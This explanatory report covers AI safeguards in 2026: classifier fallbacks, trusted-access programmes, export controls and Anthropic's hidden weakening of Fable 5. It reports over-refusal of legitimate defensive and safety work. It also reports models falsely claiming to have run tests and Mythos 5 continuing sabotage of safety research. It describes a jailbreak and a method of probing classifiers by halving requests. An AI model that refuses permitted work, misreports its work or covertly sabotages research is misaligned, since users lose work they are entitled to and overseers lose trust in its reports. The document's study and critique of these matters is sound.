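The September release made a similar change for cybersecurity. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction came from a change in policy, not a more accurate classifier. Requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission) still went to Opus. The safeguards also still visibly lowered performance on a newer coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored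 60.9%.

### Defenders and safety researchers

Trained refusals create similar problems for people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

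The models refused most often where defenders have to handle the same material as attackers. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

Models refused more often when students explained their purpose. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised or were defending a system, and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Students may have explained themselves more often when a request sounded suspicious, which could account for some of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts to remove the explanation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the explanation itself increased refusals.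 A likely reason is that attackers often falsely claim authorisation, so training may have taught the models to treat such claims as a warning sign.

The study found a 50% refusal rate for prompts that had both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation. This is one of its most striking figures, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts fit that description.

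Linder and colleagues object that anyone can invent a purpose. That is a good reason to give stated purposes little weight, but it doesn't justify treating an honest explanation as evidence of guilt. The effect could be worse for software agents that defend a network automatically, because their standing instructions are likely to say that they are authorised, and they may be unable to reword a refused request as a person would.

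In a small experiment, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* found something similar in AI safety research. It asked four models, in three runs, to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe ones of similar length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete or poorer answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. The experiment tested only one task and one phrase, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

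Newer models may have less of this problem. When Anthropic tested requests for programming help with a clear safety purpose, Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model it had tested, and Fable 5's was only slightly higher. The test didn't cover work with harmful text, which caused the trouble in the earlier experiment.

### When a good reason makes little difference

Some people have a good reason for wanting to break a rule, such as a journalist trying to get around a censor. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models take such reasons into account. They used another model to write 1,290 requests for help in evading rules set by 19 kinds of authority, from governments to landlords. In the control cases the rule was fair. In the others there was a strong reason not to follow it:

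- The authority had no right to make the rule.
- The rule itself was unjust or absurd.
- The authority applied a reasonable rule unfairly.
- The user's situation justified an exception.

Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the way around it, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues then collected answers from 18 model configurations in seven families. GPT-5.4 graded the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if the user could use it to get around the rule. Sympathy or a suggestion to see a lawyer counted as a refusal.

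The models refused 75.4% of requests to evade rules that didn't deserve compliance. They helped with 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. Dangerous knowledge doesn't explain most of the refusals, since the models still refused 59.6% of requests that required none.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of their answers about bad rules. More than half of the refusals also included this discussion, so a model could recognise the problem with a rule and still decline to help. The true share is probably below 57.5%, because human reviewers found that the grader credited models with this reasoning too readily.

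Making a model more permissive doesn't solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, the highest share in the study, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair ones. Pattison and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 32 models in which the safer models also tended to refuse more requests they should have answered. The rank correlation between safety scores and excessive refusals was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

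The models' caution has a reasonable defence. The researchers knew that each bad rule was bad because they had designed it that way, whereas a model has only the user's account. If a sympathetic story were enough to get help, people would invent one. The study covers the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers. But a user's reasons have even less influence on a classifier that blocks a whole subject, since its decision depends mainly on the request's topic.

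### Was the early release worth it?

Anthropic replies to its critics that the broad biology classifier let everyone else use Fable 5 sooner. It says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release "by weeks or months". The August revision came 58 days after launch, but the public had access for only about 39 of those days because of the export controls. Anthropic could hardly have planned for that interruption, which made its decision less beneficial but not unreasonable.

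The early release looks better than waiting, even for biologists. They would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, so although the broad classifier interrupted them and led to some fees, it didn't take away any ability they already had. The main argument for waiting is that attackers might get past the safeguards during the extra weeks of access.

Critics have a stronger case if the alternative was to release Fable 5 on the same day with a narrower classifier. That would have been better if

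G × v > M × h

where G is the number of harmless requests that the narrower classifier would let through, v is the average benefit of getting Fable 5's answer instead of Opus's, M is the number of additional harmful requests it would miss, and h is the expected harm from each. In the example at the start of this section, an 85% fall in false positives frees about 8,500 requests. If the narrower classifier also catches 97 harmful requests instead of 99, M is 2, and the broad classifier is worth keeping only if h is more than 4,250 times v. That is easy to believe of help with a biological weapon and hard to believe of help with an ordinary computer virus. If M is zero, the additional blocking achieves nothing.

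Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing four kinds of data:

- The catch rates of the June and August classifiers on the same set of attacks would give M.
- Blind expert ratings of Fable 5's and Opus's answers to a sample of wrongly blocked requests would give v, ideally for each profession separately.
- A human review of randomly chosen flags would show how many harmful requests the classifiers really stop.
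- A record of how Anthropic built the August classifier would show whether it depended on complaints and conversations from after the launch. If it did, waiting might have taken much longer than 58 days.

The requests for the ratings and the review would come from the traffic that Anthropic retains for 30 days. That traffic can't be used to estimate h, the harm from one more missed request, because nobody has observed enough AI-assisted biological attacks. So two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about the launch classifier.

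## Who gets the unrestricted model, and who decides?

A developer can lift a broad restriction for people it has checked, such as vaccine researchers and security testers, without having to improve its classifier. This is called trusted access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the company's version as "an identity and trust-based framework". Such a programme adds information the classifier lacks about who is asking and on whose authority.

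### How an applicant gets in

Under the December 2026 terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small penetration-testing firm that wants Claude to help it write exploits needs Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers. An administrator applies for the whole firm and supplies its legal name, address and registration number, along with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

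The firm must then prove that it does this kind of work. Either an official testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a software flaw is enough. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. It must also attest to its own security, including background checks and sign-in methods that resist phishing.

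Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, though high demand has lengthened the wait. Approval covers up to 75 people on the team named in the application, and only for work on the firm's own systems. Anthropic normally retains their data to check for misuse. The firm's whole business is work for clients, but it needs a second approval to use Claude for that. Clients may then receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Every tier forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and none loosens the biology safeguards. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

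OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, follows similar steps. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, verifies the applicant's business, and OpenAI then runs its own checks. Even after approval, the model keeps its normal safeguards until an administrator switches on the looser ones for particular users or projects. Google DeepMind's equivalent, the *Fairwind Program*, adds background checks on an applicant's security history and ethical record, and requires members to track how their employees use the model.

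Anthropic and OpenAI each judge new attempts by applicants they have refused. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Members can also challenge a block they think is mistaken, and Anthropic (2026) promised in a letter to one firm that its team would review the specific case. Individuals who apply to OpenAI have less recourse. Some can attempt verification again, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI found its own technical error in the verification process, it removed the affected individuals' access, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

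### What approval unlocks

OpenAI tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The standard model answered 1.5% of them, and the version for the lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, answered 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removes the safeguards around the model, so the tiny gain suggests that most of these refusals came from the model's own training. But OpenAI intends Blue for ordinary defensive work, where these figures probably understate its value.

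The table compares the main programmes on their terms in late 2026.

| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that can prove they do offensive testing, with up to 75 users | Exploit development and authorised break-ins |
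| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users; Project Glasswing members also move here | Research into the most severe techniques |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 |
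| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and other partners | Google's specialised cybersecurity model |

The biology programme is less developed than the others. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it as invite-only in early September. Anthropic developed it with the US government and has enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

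The programmes also differ in size. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was then extending verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a third-party summary. Google had more than 650 Fairwind partners by September, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). These totals cover models of different strength. They also exclude applicants the companies refused, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from them.

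### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for the most permissive tiers at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic does let them use Mythos models through Defense Access, so a researcher working alone can get help confirming a flaw but not developing an exploit. At OpenAI, an individual normally can't get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2, because that requires Daybreak Red. Access for biology is stricter still. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits its mission, so a capable biologist between jobs would not qualify.

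Small firms can apply to Anthropic's programme, but a new company must wait until it has been registered for a year. That rule makes some sense, since a criminal could otherwise register a company and apply the next day. It also gives established competitors a year's head start with the stronger tool.

People in poorer countries face several obstacles. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and says Daybreak "isn't available in every region". Anthropic considers an applicant's surroundings. The October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed the local legal environment and the risks that someone diverts the capabilities or compels a member to hand over access. An honest security team can't do much about what its government might demand. How often these obstacles exclude people in poorer countries depends on approval rates by country, which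 can't be worked out from the terms.

Being large or well known doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might repurpose the capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Anthropic's current target for processing Defense Access applications is two days, which would still be a long time in the middle of an attack, so defenders have to apply before they know they need the help.

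### Why developers start with institutions

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing began with a small group to give the most important defenders a head start. Flynn gives the same reason for Google's programme. If one company's software runs in thousands of hospitals, an hour spent repairing it protects far more people than an hour of work by a lone researcher.

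Institutions are also easier to check, and a developer can require them to control their own staff. Limits on numbers matter too. Suppose each approved person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or letting someone steal it, and that these risks are independent. With 40 organisations and 25 users in each, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

With 75 users in each, it is

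1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the developer approved 100,000 people, a failure would be practically certain. This calculation leaves out the attacks that the additional defenders would prevent. It also depends on the developer knowing who has access, and the developer did not know that the contractors who reached Mythos Preview had it.

A developer can reach more defenders by sharing the model's results with them instead of giving them direct access. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security, which scans their own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic also created a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. OpenAI's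 *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access.

This arrangement gives Anthropic considerable power over the security industry. Outside companies need its approval for each security product they want to sell that is built on the less restricted models, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. The exclusion has a sound safety reason, since a product that passes on any prompt would give the model to people nobody has checked. But Anthropic also gains from the rule because it sells its own scanner.

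OpenAI and Google also have commercial interests in who gets access. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Organisations often have to become customers before they can get trusted access. Applicants to Google's programme go through their Google Cloud account team, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. However, OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee entry to Daybreak.

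### Letting defenders go first

A staged release applies the same idea temporarily. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). Trusted cyber defenders got it first. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google planned to admit paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone.

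The defenders' head start lasted 13 days. That may be enough to find serious flaws and repair a few of them, but large organisations often take longer to install an ordinary update. Safety explains why defenders got access first, but it doesn't fully explain why paying users came next. A payment record helps a company identify a user, but it is weak evidence of good intentions.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it made wider access depend on evidence as well as time. OpenAI had judged that Astra could, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. It gave the full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government, and said it would admit more people once it was confident that the model helped defenders without too much risk of misuse. That is a better reason for widening access than the passing of two weeks. But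 OpenAI declined to name the testers and would itself judge when the condition was met, so outsiders could not check either decision.

### The June 2026 export controls

For part of June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's best models. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. Their report prompted the government to place export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after release.

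Export controls limit who may receive a product, in this case by nationality. An internet address suggests which country a visitor is in, but doesn't show their nationality. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were publicly urging the government to lift the ban.

The government first allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). International partners in Project Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic coordinated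 their access to Mythos 5 with the government.

The controls led Anthropic to close a known gap in under three weeks, and government researchers tested the repair. But nationality had little to do with the problem. The jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and the ban stopped foreign hospitals from using the model for anything. Anthropic also maintained that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. If so, withholding Fable 5 from the public for most of June provided very little protection.

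The episode also shows that a national gatekeeper puts its own country's interests first. American infrastructure operators regained Mythos 5 before anyone else, while access for users abroad depended on a government they can't vote out. The US government had a strong reason to protect its own infrastructure, but a company defending a power grid in Kenya or Brazil needed the model for the same purpose.

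### The December 2026 cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then announced the discovery on 5 December 2026 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which named no algorithms and gave no methods. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

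The secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw. A programmer usually needs the details of a flaw to repair it, but organisations can switch to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

The planned safeguards are harder to design. Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a classifier that blocks new attacks could also block the research that shows whether a replacement is safe. Many of these cryptographers work at universities in countries whose governments may not have received a briefing. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's report *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

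The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. There is a serious argument for the request, because a spy or a disgruntled employee could steal each new discovery before the rest of the world has switched standards. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, so it could benefit from a weakness that remains secret.

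In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, objects to slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others can make the same discoveries, a pause mainly delays the people who would have reported them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument but doesn't settle how much to publish. She and the companies could agree to keep the methods secret for now while the research continues.

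### Company, government or independent body

A company knows its model and can act quickly. Anthropic sees how members use Claude, and it contained the April breach of Mythos Preview soon after learning about it, which no outside committee could have done. But the company also sells the product, may compete with the applicant, and reviews its own refusals.

A government can apply the same rule to every developer in its country, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a permissive one. It also has intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups, and citizens in a democracy can hold it to account. The US government already helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. But a government may use a legal tool that doesn't fit the problem, as the June controls show, and it has military and economic interests of its own, as the NSA's request shows.

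An independent body with no product to sell and no spy agency to supply could license security researchers or biologists, much as medical boards license doctors. If every developer accepted the same licence, a small firm would qualify once instead of separately with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A refused applicant could appeal to people with no stake in the result. Anthropic already accepts testing accreditations from outside organisations as evidence.

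Established security companies could dominate such a body and write rules that exclude newcomers. Anthropic is drafting a common framework for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, which could make the companies' responses more consistent. But small firms and foreign researchers need a say in rules about who gets access. An outside body would also be slow in an emergency, so it would be sensible to let the company suspend a member immediately and require the independent body to decide within days whether the suspension stands.

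## Should users be told when an answer has been weakened?

When Anthropic rejects a security researcher's application to its verification programme, the researcher knows and can reapply or try another company's model. Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with a training pipeline on 9 June 2026 might have received a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it, and so had no reason to try another model.

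### The dispute of June 2026

Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards in two places that day but mentioned the hidden measure in only one. Its launch announcement covered the three restrictions with a visible fallback and left out the one on frontier LLM development. Anthropic also said there that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of the total. Those sessions could include some in which the hidden measure acted, and the claim did not hold for them, although they were too few to affect an average.

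The announcement referred readers to the system card for the wider set of safeguards, and the card described the hidden measure in its introduction. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026), who found the passage through a post by Jonathon Ready, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" about chip design in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

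For the organisations concerned, the share of affected requests could have been much higher than 0.03%. If 0.1% of organisations sent an average amount of traffic each, and all the affected requests came from them, the measure would have touched

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests. Companies that train large models probably send far more than the average. If they sent 20 times as much, the share would be 1.5%, which is still 50 times the figure for all traffic.

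The protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as open-source researchers who usually don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it would discredit safety arguments in general. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined the model becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's description of the measure didn't cover such medical research, but users couldn't see where the boundary was. Some users were already suspicious because Anthropic had changed Claude Code without announcing it earlier in the year, and developers said the changes had made it worse.

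Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned AI. He builds models for a living, so the restriction covered his own field, and he said he could no longer trust the best available model there. He also questioned how seriously Anthropic took its own procedures, arguing that if its leadership considered them non-negotiable, it would not have released the model with an unclear filter on one of the company's main concerns.

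Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company's account for developers announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert added a note to his article on 11 June, crediting the company for acting quickly but saying that the change had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the matter mostly solved. He gave the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the mistake had happened.

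Anthropic also revised the system card on 11 June and listed the edits in a changelog. It replaced the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. Anthropic still acknowledges in the card that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But the revised introduction no longer contains the traffic estimate or the names of the three methods, so readers have to find them in quotations such as Willison's. Few people can have tried the visible version before July, because the export controls took Fable 5 offline on 12 June.

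### Which models still have the restriction

Anthropic kept the restriction and later extended it to a model outside the Fable line.

| Model | Restriction on frontier LLM development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Yes | Fable 5 gave a weakened answer, without notice |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Yes | Opus 4.8 answered at first; Opus 5 answers now |
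| Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | Opus 5 answers |

API customers get these substitute answers only if they have requested fallback.

Fable 5.1 also restricts some AI R&D tasks, but it is the least obvious case because Anthropic names only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects in the introduction to its system card. In a footnote about its tests of the complete system, Anthropic says it used Opus 5 as the fallback for "AI R&D-related blocks". It confirms the restriction on the help page for the Fable models, which lists a narrow set of frontier LLM tasks on which Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all fall back. These include distributed training, chip design, and writing kernels (small programs that make a chip carry out one kind of calculation efficiently) for certain non-standard chips.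 The entries for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Opus 5 is an odd substitute. In its system card, Anthropic rates its AI research and development abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. A Fable 5 user whose request falls back to Opus 5 may therefore lose very little. The loss could be larger on a specialised task such as chip design, or for users of the newer Fable models. The notice identifies the model that answered, but the user still has to work out whether the answer is any worse.

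### Anthropic's case for secrecy

Anthropic explained, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that making it robust takes time and blocks more harmless requests. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner.

A visible fallback lets an attacker see whether each attempt triggered the classifier. Suppose that one sentence in a 64-sentence request triggers it. The attacker can send half of the request and check for a fallback to learn which half contains the sentence. Repeating this with the half that contains it finds the sentence in six tests. Real classifiers evaluate a request as a whole, which makes the search messier, but the attacker still gets a clear result from each test.

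When weakening is hidden, an attacker has to infer from the quality of the answers whether a request triggered it. Suppose the model normally solves a task 80% of the time and weakening lowers this to 60%. The attacker learns almost nothing from a single failure. Detecting the difference fairly reliably takes about 80 attempts at each of two versions of the request, or about 160 in total, whereas one attempt at each would be enough if users were told.

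That is an obstacle for an individual, but a smaller one for a company that trains frontier models, because such companies routinely run thousands of automated tests. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, on whom contract terms and account bans have little effect. Those are the users best equipped to measure a hidden drop in quality, and Anthropic had told them in a public document that it existed. A graduate student whose harmless request set off the detector would have been much less likely to find out that the answer had been weakened.

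Anthropic's approach to biology also weakens its case for concealment. It chose a visible fallback for biology, where a successful evasion could contribute to a weapon, but hid the measure on training pipelines, where any harm would come later and through another company's model. If it accepted that people would probe the biology classifier, it needed a special reason to hide this measure. The best available reason is that Anthropic had been running biology classifiers for over a year, while a robust visible classifier for frontier LLM development would have taken time to build. This delay is a better reason for a temporary measure than for a permanent policy.

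Anthropic also had other ways to make probing harder. It keeps traffic for 30 days and could recognise a long run of near-identical requests. It also charges for requests blocked in this category, though the fee alone is a weak deterrent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each cost $100. But each blocked request also counts against the customer's rate limits, which slows a large search.

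When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that harmless users would see more false positives. By September, it listed frontier LLM development among the categories where it measured few false positives. It hasn't published the rate, so outsiders can't compare the visible classifier with the 0.03% estimate for the hidden measure. But within three months, the visible classifier was evidently accurate enough for Anthropic to feel justified in billing people for its blocks.

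Mowshowitz thinks visibility would be worth the price even if it meant far more blocked requests. He compares a visible drop to Opus in 0.3% of cases, ten times the hidden rate, with a situation in which people worry about 3% of their queries. In a million requests, the hidden measure would weaken 300 answers and raise doubts about 30,000, while the visible one would send 3,000 to Opus. If a hidden weakening costs a user as much as a fallback, the hidden measure does more damage overall when

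300c + 30,000d > 3,000c

where c is the cost of a fallback and d is the cost of a doubt. This is true whenever d is more than 9% of c. If a fallback wastes ten minutes of someone's time, a doubt has to waste only 54 seconds. Mowshowitz offered his percentages as illustrations, and nobody has measured how many users really worried. But the calculation shows how a measure that rarely acts can cost more through suspicion than through weakened answers.

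### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones

Fable 5 makes many mistakes even when no safeguard acts. Anthropic's system card documents cases in which the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not, and based a security finding on a test it never ran. An engineer who received work like this on 9 June could not have known whether the faults were the model's own errors or the effect of the safeguard.

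Take a company in which the measure weakens 1.5% of answers, and suppose that every weakened answer is poor and that 10% of the others are poor anyway. Then the share of poor answers that the measure caused is

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.985 × 0.10) ≈ 13%

If the safeguard were hidden, the engineers would be wrong about seven times in eight when they blamed it for a poor answer. If they never blamed it, they would sometimes spend hours looking for a fault in their own instructions. With a visible fallback, they know which answers are affected and can reword the request or turn to another model.

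Users can also report a mistaken intervention only if they know about it. When Anthropic announced the change, it asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports help it tune the classifiers. Its statement that hidden safeguards produce "very few false positives" would therefore have rested on its own measurements, without the user reports that might have corrected them.

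Hidden weakening can also spoil research that relies on the model. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to write code for two ways of organising a training run, and the model would normally succeed 80% of the time with either. If the detector flags 30% of the attempts at the second method, and flagged attempts succeed only 50% of the time, the group will measure a success rate of

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

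and may conclude that the second method is harder. Repeating the experiment won't help, because the error doesn't average out, and a larger sample only makes the false difference look more certain. A visible fallback can distort the average in the same way, but the group can count the affected attempts and report or exclude them. Anthropic could state that a fifth of its own Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 because each fallback left a record.

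Researchers who study whether models sabotage people's work have a worse problem, because hidden weakening looks much like the behaviour they are trying to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether Claude models undermine AI safety research. In one test, it gives a model a record of earlier work in which the model has already begun to undermine the research, then checks whether the model continues. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of cases and Opus 5 in 0.1% (2 of 1,482 samples). The Institute ran its tests of Opus 5 without any external safety classifiers. An outside group that used the public product in June would have had no such assurance, and could have mistaken Anthropic's measure for a misaligned model, or the reverse.

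Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 assesses the risk that the model might covertly undermine research and development at other well-resourced AI developers. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between that concern and the new restriction. The two positions are compatible, since a company can limit its own product and still want the model never to make that decision itself. But if the company limits the model secretly, a developer who finds signs of sabotage loses one of the main reasons to suspect the model, because the company's restriction could have produced the same signs.

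Mowshowitz also defends Anthropic by arguing that every AI company shapes its models in ways users can't see, for example to keep them from writing sexual or violent material, and that the companies don't always know what their training has inhibited. That is true, and no developer could list every such effect. But a weakness that comes from training is present in every copy of the model, so anyone can measure it once and plan around it. The hidden measure in Fable 5 was applied to some requests and not others, depending on a detector whose decisions users couldn't see.

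### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a published document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. This document is separate from the lists of classifier rules that are also called constitutions. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that Claude should be open about declining a request, though it doesn't have to give its reasons. Claude should not deliver "a lower-quality or watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise", which Anthropic classed as a form of dishonesty. Anthropic also listed secretly withholding effort among the things a safe model doesn't do.

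The fallback notice meets this standard, because the user learns that Fable 5 did not answer and need not learn exactly why. The original measure did not meet it, because although Anthropic had announced publicly that some answers would be weaker, each weakened answer still looked to the user like Fable 5's best work.

Whether Claude itself would have broken the rule depends on how its answers were weakened. If Anthropic added an instruction to hold back and Claude followed it without telling the user, Claude would be doing what the constitution forbids. Steering vectors and added weights change the computation directly, so Claude could be trying as hard as ever, unaware that its ability had been reduced. Claude would then be sincere, even though the product was misleading. The constitution governs Claude's conduct and doesn't strictly bind Anthropic's engineers, but the user is equally misinformed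 under either method.

Anthropic applies a similar standard to the model in its own audits. For Fable 5.1, it measured how often the model failed to mention facts that a user would clearly find important. It also looked for "subtle unprompted differential treatment favoring self or developer", which it counts as a sign of misalignment. "Unprompted" excludes measures that the developer has chosen to apply. But a rival's engineer could not tell from outside whether the model favoured Anthropic unprompted or Anthropic had weakened it.

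### Signs of distress in the model

Anthropic also examined how the hidden measure affected the model, as part of its work on model welfare (whether an AI system has interests that deserve consideration). It tracked two concerns, described in the system card under a heading that calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

Deployed copies of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress when early prototypes of the safeguard made their reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", in which a model repeatedly tries to give one answer but produces another, a problem it had documented in Mythos Preview. It then monitored outward signs of distress and internal probes trained to detect it. The version of the safeguard it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without it.

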